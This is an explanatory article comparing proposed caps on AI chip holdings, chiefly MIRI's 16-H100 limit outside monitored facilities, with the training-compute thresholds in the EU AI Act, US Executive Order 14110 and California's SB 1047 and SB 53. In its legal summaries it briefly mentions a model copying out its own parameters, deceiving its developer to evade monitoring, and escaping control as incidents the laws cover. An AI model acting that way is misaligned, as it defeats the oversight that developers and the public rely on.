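# Caps on AI chip holdings compared with training-compute thresholds in AI law

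## What is the difference between limiting chips and setting a threshold on training?

AI laws in the European Union and California identify the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked on taking office. A cap on chip holdings would instead limit how many AI chips anyone may hold outside monitored facilities. The idea comes mainly from people who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A cap measures the computing capacity somebody has, even if the chips have never run, rather than the computation that went into a model.

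The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, is a leading advocate of such a cap. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Members of MIRI's governance team then drafted a treaty to prevent this, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft limits both chips and training, so the same people can support both kinds of rule.

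### Chips, clusters and the life of a model

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic of machine learning, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft uses computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers network chips into clusters that work on a single task. A state-of-the-art training run often needs tens of thousands of chips, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

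A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of data through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step to improve its predictions. Post-training is any further training after that. It includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Inference is using the finished model to produce outputs, which does not change the parameters.

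These stages use very different amounts of computation. A single answer to a user takes far less than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a popular service gives so many answers that its inference can eventually use several orders of magnitude more computation than its training. When Heim and Koessler wrote, post-training usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Even so, it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Post-training's share may not stay this low, because developers were putting more and more computation into reinforcement learning, as Barnett (2025) noted in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

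Training thresholds always count pre-training and sometimes count post-training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing threshold regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference. A holdings cap covers all three uses, because a company can use the same chips to pre-train a model one month and answer users' questions the next.

### An amount of work and a speed

Two abbreviations that look almost alike cause much of the confusion in this field. FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and a count of FLOP measures an amount of work, like the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast the work is done, like the car's speed.

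The computation a set of chips performs equals their combined peak speed, times the length of time they run, times the share of that speed they actually use. Engineers call this share utilisation, and it falls below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the documentation of a software library for training, defines it as the model's operations per second divided by the hardware's peak. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that peak for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and at half the peak it would perform half as many.

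Developers use this relation to report their own figures. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, estimates the total for its large model with the hardware-based method in the EU's guidelines, using utilisation measured in actual training runs. The other method uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data instead of the hardware, and a developer knows these before training begins. Both methods require deciding what counts as one operation, since chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues would count operations both as performed and converted to their 16-bit equivalent, then take the higher total, presumably so that developers can't lower it by changing number format.

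Some policy papers confuse the two units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, then lists values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, which are training totals. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP/s would take about 100 billion H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One participant in the discussion under *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a forum post about this confusion, complained that readers often mistook training compute figures for a measure of performance.

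A chip cap limits how fast an owner can compute, but the owner of a small cluster may run it for as long as they like. Scher and colleagues rely on the cluster's slowness to limit the total amount of computation. MIRI estimates that the largest unmonitored cluster its draft allows would need two years to reach the total at which the draft bans training. A training threshold applies regardless of speed, so a week-long run on a huge cluster counts the same as a year-long run on a modest one if both use the same amount of computation.

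### Object, moment and consequence

Rules about computation differ in what they regulate, in when they take effect and in what follows for whoever crosses the line.

A compute limit or threshold may apply to a model, a developer or a stock of chips. The EU's AI Act classifies models, and the American order of 2023 placed duties on the companies developing them. The unit does not settle which of these is covered, since limits in FLOP do not always apply to models, nor limits in FLOP/s to chips. Barnett, who is at MIRI, describes a "FLOP cap" that would give each researcher or company a budget of operations, say 10²¹ a month, however many models they trained with it. He contrasts it with a "hardware cap" on the computing hardware they may own and use; a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five H100s or sixteen A100s. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a hard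 limit in FLOP/s on the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs, so its owner could hold any number of chips and still comply.

A cap takes effect when someone acquires or connects chips, possibly long before anyone has planned a training run. A training threshold can apply before, during or after a run. The executive order required notice of both planned and ongoing development. MIRI's draft requires advance approval for medium-sized runs and lets inspectors pause them. The European duties include reporting serious incidents, most of which can happen only once a model exists.

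In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI writes that it would ideally limit capabilities directly. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI argues that containing a dangerous model may be impossible by then. A limit on training operations can apply before training starts.

A limit applied beforehand still requires a way to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them. A cap on chip holdings avoids relying on those figures, but enforcing it requires finding the chips.

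Exceeding either kind of limit may trigger a duty to report or to assess risks, a licence requirement, or a prohibition. Both can be mild or strict, though chip caps look stricter because campaigners for a ban propose them, while the familiar training thresholds involve paperwork. The executive order also contained a reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain capacity, which Heim and Koessler distinguish from training thresholds. That rule applied to the mere possession of infrastructure, and owners who reported could keep their machines. MIRI's draft, meanwhile, bans training above a threshold outright.

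Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the limits in eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. For *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, they list only a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other three with figures are MIRI's draft, Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which all limit both the total amount and the speed of computation.

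| Proposal | Total: banned above | Total: reporting, licence or monitoring above | Speed: banned above | Speed: reporting, licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

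MIRI's cap on chips is the tightest of the three in the table, but it does not ban owning more. Larger clusters are allowed in declared facilities where inspectors can monitor their use. The draft's flat prohibition applies to training. How severe a rule is, therefore, is a separate choice from whether it covers chips or training.

### Why regulators count computation at all

Regulators use computation as a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model will be, which they cannot measure in advance.

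The argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk begins with scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the computation used in training and a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. More training computation lowers the loss fairly smoothly. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. None of these relationships is exact, and Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, still call training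 compute a very crude proxy for risk.

They prefer it to the alternatives for practical reasons. Developers can estimate the figure before training, and usually do so anyway because large runs are expensive. If training methods stay the same, cutting computation to stay below a threshold also makes the model weaker. Training costs rise with the figure too, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. At the optimistic 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

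None of these advantages is permanent. As computation gets cheaper, more developers cross any fixed threshold. Methods also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not always track their exact computation totals. It suggests counting inference as well as training, because a developer can use either to improve performance.

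Errors in a compute threshold matter more when the rules attached to it are stricter. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and they argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. MIRI does the reverse and would ban training above a total lower than that of today's leading models, though it grants that computation is only roughly linked to capability. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on an assessment, whereas a ban prevents the model from being built. MIRI accepts that loss because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and because it regards a single failure as irreversible.

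All of this concerns computation as a sign of capability, and it applies to chips only indirectly, through the training they make possible. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) call computation the most regulable input to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain. Most of these properties belong to physical objects, which makes hardware attractive to regulators. A government can see a large data centre, block a chip's export and count the chips a factory ships, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Operations leave only records after they are performed. MIRI's own argument that outsiders could verify training totals relies on monitoring the chips, so a training limit also requires some oversight of hardware unless regulators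 take developers at their word.

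## What do the training thresholds in EU, US and Californian law measure and require?

Laws that use a training threshold require developers who exceed it to notify an authority, assess risks or publish safety plans, but none of them forbids training a model above it. The laws differ in what they count, which developers they cover and who can change the threshold.

The European Union sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, while the 2023 US executive order and the Californian bills set theirs at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore subject to the EU's strictest rules for models but falls outside California's law.

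### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and adds stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The stricter rules apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

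Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The model's provider can try to rebut that presumption. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold, or once they know it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, they should still track the running total and notify the Commission if later training pushes the model over the threshold. The notification has to include the compute figure to two significant digits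 and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it.

To escape the stricter rules, a provider must show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Its evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it considers the underlying risks to be still present. It treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, so a model's case for exemption may improve as its rivals advance, even though its training compute stays the same. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments and end only if the Commission accepts them. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change.

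The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ in the stricter class by designating it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. No single figure is decisive. Six months after a designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess it.

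### Counting the operations

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no compute figure, so the Commission's guidelines add a second, much lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. To set that figure, the Commission started from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It estimated that eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train.

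The lower figure of 10²³ operations is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. An unusually versatile model can qualify even if it was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations.

For six of the eight estimates, the European Commission used a simple formula. It applies to large language models that use all of their parameters on every piece of text:

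C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the token passes through the model, and about four more occur when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

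The count for the 10²³ indicator includes only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the use of a model to generate synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. A provider that merges the parameters of earlier models into a new one must also include the computation used to train the earlier models.

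Several kinds of computation stay out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
- testing the model, including safety tests
- failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching the staff better methods
- training a separate reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning
- training the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

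The exclusion for distillation means that a new model may stay below 10²⁵ even if its parent is far above it.

Under EU rules, an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, whereas the count in MIRI's draft agreement depends on number format. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, if the provider documents its assumptions. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith for a model that actually took slightly more than 10²⁵.

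These counting rules are the European Commission's interpretation of the Act. According to its *General FAQ*, they are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run begins as part of that model's lifecycle. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards its total training compute, so a model that enters the market below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations can exceed it after release.

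A different company that modifies the model usually has no such duties. It becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly, and the Commission's indicator for this is that the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Companies often can't find out or estimate the original figure, in which case they should use a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed number would have treated the two differently.

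The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the changes it made. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications today use a third of the original model's training compute. Heim and Koessler's low figures for post-training support this. The one-third rule is mainly meant for a future in which companies use far more compute to modify each other's models.

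### European duties and enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models under free and open-source licences can skip some of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

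Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, which is a structured search for weaknesses and possible misuse. They must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, starting with the main pre-training run. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if the model itself copies them out of the developer's systems.

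These duties apply to companies anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market. A company can do this by selling access to the model, or by using it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it supplies or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that used a model only for research would therefore seem to fall outside these rules, however many operations the training took.

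The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers to demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a recall, the strongest of these measures, does not stop the developer from training another model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) distinguishes these duties from the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, which the EU postponed in July 2026.

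The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. In late August it sent requests for information on safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, some of which were Chinese, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

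Most of the best-known developers try to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Other providers have to explain how they comply by different means, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models.

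### Proposals to change the European figure

Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure when necessary to keep up with the technology, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission may also add other indicators, such as benchmark results. It can make either change without a new law, through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

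The Commission has so far left the threshold at 10²⁵. A review of it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), while work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. Article 51, as in force on 27 July 2026, still contained the original number after the EU had amended other parts of the Act.

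A higher line would release some models from the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate any of them individually.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used a training-compute threshold to decide which companies had to report to the federal government. It targeted what it called dual-use foundation models, broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order left the technical definition to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update it regularly, and set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations meant that developers could not avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic instead of floating-point.

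For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Such models are usually much smaller than leading language models, but officials worried that they might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The order did not specify whether later fine-tuning counted towards either threshold.

Companies above the threshold had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training process and the parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. A separate provision covered owners of large computing clusters. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the government has long used to collect information from industry. Companies did not need permission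 to start training, and the reporting duty did not require them to meet any safety standard.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule. Congress has not replaced the order with a federal training threshold.

### California's two attempts

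SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and added a cost test. It covered a model if its training exceeded that threshold and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

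The cost test would have raised the effective threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ before reaching $100 million. The threshold would have risen further as computation became cheaper.

Of the laws discussed here, SB 1047 came closest to regulating training itself. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have set up a Frontier Model Division within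 the state government to oversee developers' risk assessments. A developer that met the bill's conditions could have trained a model of any size.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out models by their size and cost. He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most powerful models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, *SB 53* (2025).

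Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the figure of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations but drops the cost test. The count is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, because the statute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute does not address details that the European guidelines cover, such as how to treat synthetic data or distillation.

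A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use 10²⁶ operations. When it releases a new model, or a substantially changed version of an old one, a frontier developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers.

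The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

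Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of these models, normally every three months. The requirement covers unreleased models, which the European rules cover only in certain cases.

California's penalties are modest compared with the EU's. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations still has the basic duties, but the law sets no civil penalty if it fails to publish its report. The state does not routinely check developers' counts of operations.

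California can change its compute threshold only by passing a new statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders could verify it. Verification is a weakness of the present definition, because an outsider can't easily establish how many operations went into a model.

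| | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14110 | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force |
| Main line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
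| What counts | All computation that adds to capability, including fine-tuning and non-public synthetic data | Training; no detail on fine-tuning | Initial training; separate line for fine-tuning | Initial training plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Who is covered | Providers that place models on the EU market | Companies developing such models or intending to | Developers of covered models | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
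| What follows | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Reports to the federal government | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Public reports and incident reports; for large developers also a risk framework |
| Who checks | AI Office of the European Commission | Department of Commerce | Independent auditors and the Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue |
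| Who can change the number | Commission, by delegated act | Secretary of Commerce | State agency, from 2027 | Legislature, after yearly advice |

### Other states and the threat of federal pre-emption

Other American bills have also used the 10²⁶ figure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses it and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois legislators considered regulating frontier AI in SB 315. Utah's HB 286 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue, much as SB 53 does. It cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Two other Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the organisations and auditors that check AI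 systems. As introduced in 2025, neither set its scope by training compute.

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, all of the state thresholds, and SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where this happens. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws.

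None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to cancel state laws. SB 53 therefore remains in force. In early December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

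The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, which would bring back a federal training threshold at the level set in the 2023 order. As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53.

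In November Trahan published an outline that would turn this clause into a minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more than it does. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was not yet clear which parts of SB 53 would count as more protective.

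## What would MIRI's cap on unmonitored chips forbid?

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips provide outside declared and monitored facilities.

### From eight chips to sixteen

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the idea to a wide public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they suggest that international monitoring might begin once somebody has more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. A reply to critics on the book's website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, defends this suggestion but concedes that something would be lost if the law stopped individuals from owning more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs".

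Eight is only an example, and the website gives no calculation behind it. It argues that setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low, because everyone would die. A limit that is too low would stop a few people from pursuing interesting projects, and only people who could have spent at least $270,000, the price of nine H100s in 2025. On that view, it makes little sense to search for the largest data centre that would still be safe.

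The If Anyone Builds It website also has a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. According to a note to the definition, this is twice the limit that the book presents as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. The treaty also limits computing capacity instead of the number of chips, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

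Scher and colleagues kept the figure of 16 in their November 2025 report, which appeared in conference proceedings the following July. The report and the website's treaty share most of their text and differ mainly in who would be in charge. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. The report proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, in which every council member has a veto and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work.

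Under either text, the head of the technical staff could change the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

### Owning more than the limit

The limit applies only to unmonitored chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could keep all of them if it declared the data centre and let inspectors in. People often take the proposal to mean that nobody could own more than eight GPUs, or 16. This is an easy mistake to make, because the website's reply to the complaint about controlling how many chips individuals own begins with "Yes".

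Scher and colleagues say that governments need not take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller collections might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since many companies already rent chips from cloud providers and use them remotely. It would still be a real change for a laboratory that wants its machines on its own premises, for instance because its data are confidential.

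Owners would lose much of their freedom to decide how to use the chips. They could still use them for work unrelated to AI or to run existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement took effect. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than inference does. If none of this gave enough assurance, owners could legally keep the chips but would have to switch them off.

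For countries outside the agreement, the proposal comes much closer to a ban on possession. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Under the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. As a last resort, members could seize or destroy clusters used to develop superintelligence.

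The report also proposes a power to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Scher and colleagues worry about breakout, a party's attempt to build superintelligence before others can stop it. A country with a large stock of chips could break out sooner after leaving the agreement, even if inspectors had monitored every chip until then. The limit would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

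### When a set of chips becomes a covered cluster

Both texts call a set of chips above the line a "covered chip cluster". A set qualifies based on its total capacity and how closely its chips are connected.

The definition measures capacity in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a unit that comes from US export controls:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a factor of two because each multiply-accumulate operation consists of one multiplication and one addition. M excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,840. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,440. Their combined speed in trillions of FLOP/s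 is also 15,840, so that number has two meanings in the definition.

Inspectors would calculate a cluster's capacity by adding up the TPP of its chips. MIRI calls the result "effective" capacity, but it is a sum of rated speeds, so it would not fall if a slow network left the chips idle half the time or if they were short of memory.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on tasks together. Chips in one building therefore count together even if no cable joins them, as do chips in different cities that share a task over a slow connection.

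Applied to four common kinds of hardware, the definition gives these results:

| Hardware | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 | about 0.17 | No |
| One server with eight H100s | 8 | No |
| Three such servers in one building | 24 | Yes |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | more than 72 | Yes |

The figure for the gaming PC comes from the TinyBox Pro, a machine with eight RTX 4090 cards. AleksandarK's *TinyGrad Showcases TinyBox Pro* gives their combined speed as 1.36 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One card therefore has about a sixth of the capacity of an H100, and it would take 94 cards to exceed the limit. A buyer would need twelve TinyBox Pros, which at $40,000 each would cost $480,000, about the same as sixteen H100s.

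The eight-chip server is at the limit that the book suggests and at half the limit in the treaty. A second server in the same room brings the total to exactly 16, where the treaty's drafting is slightly inconsistent. The definition covers clusters with a capacity "greater than" 16, but the article on consolidation describes the exempt stocks as those with "less than" 16. The definition presumably prevails, in which case the two servers are exempt.

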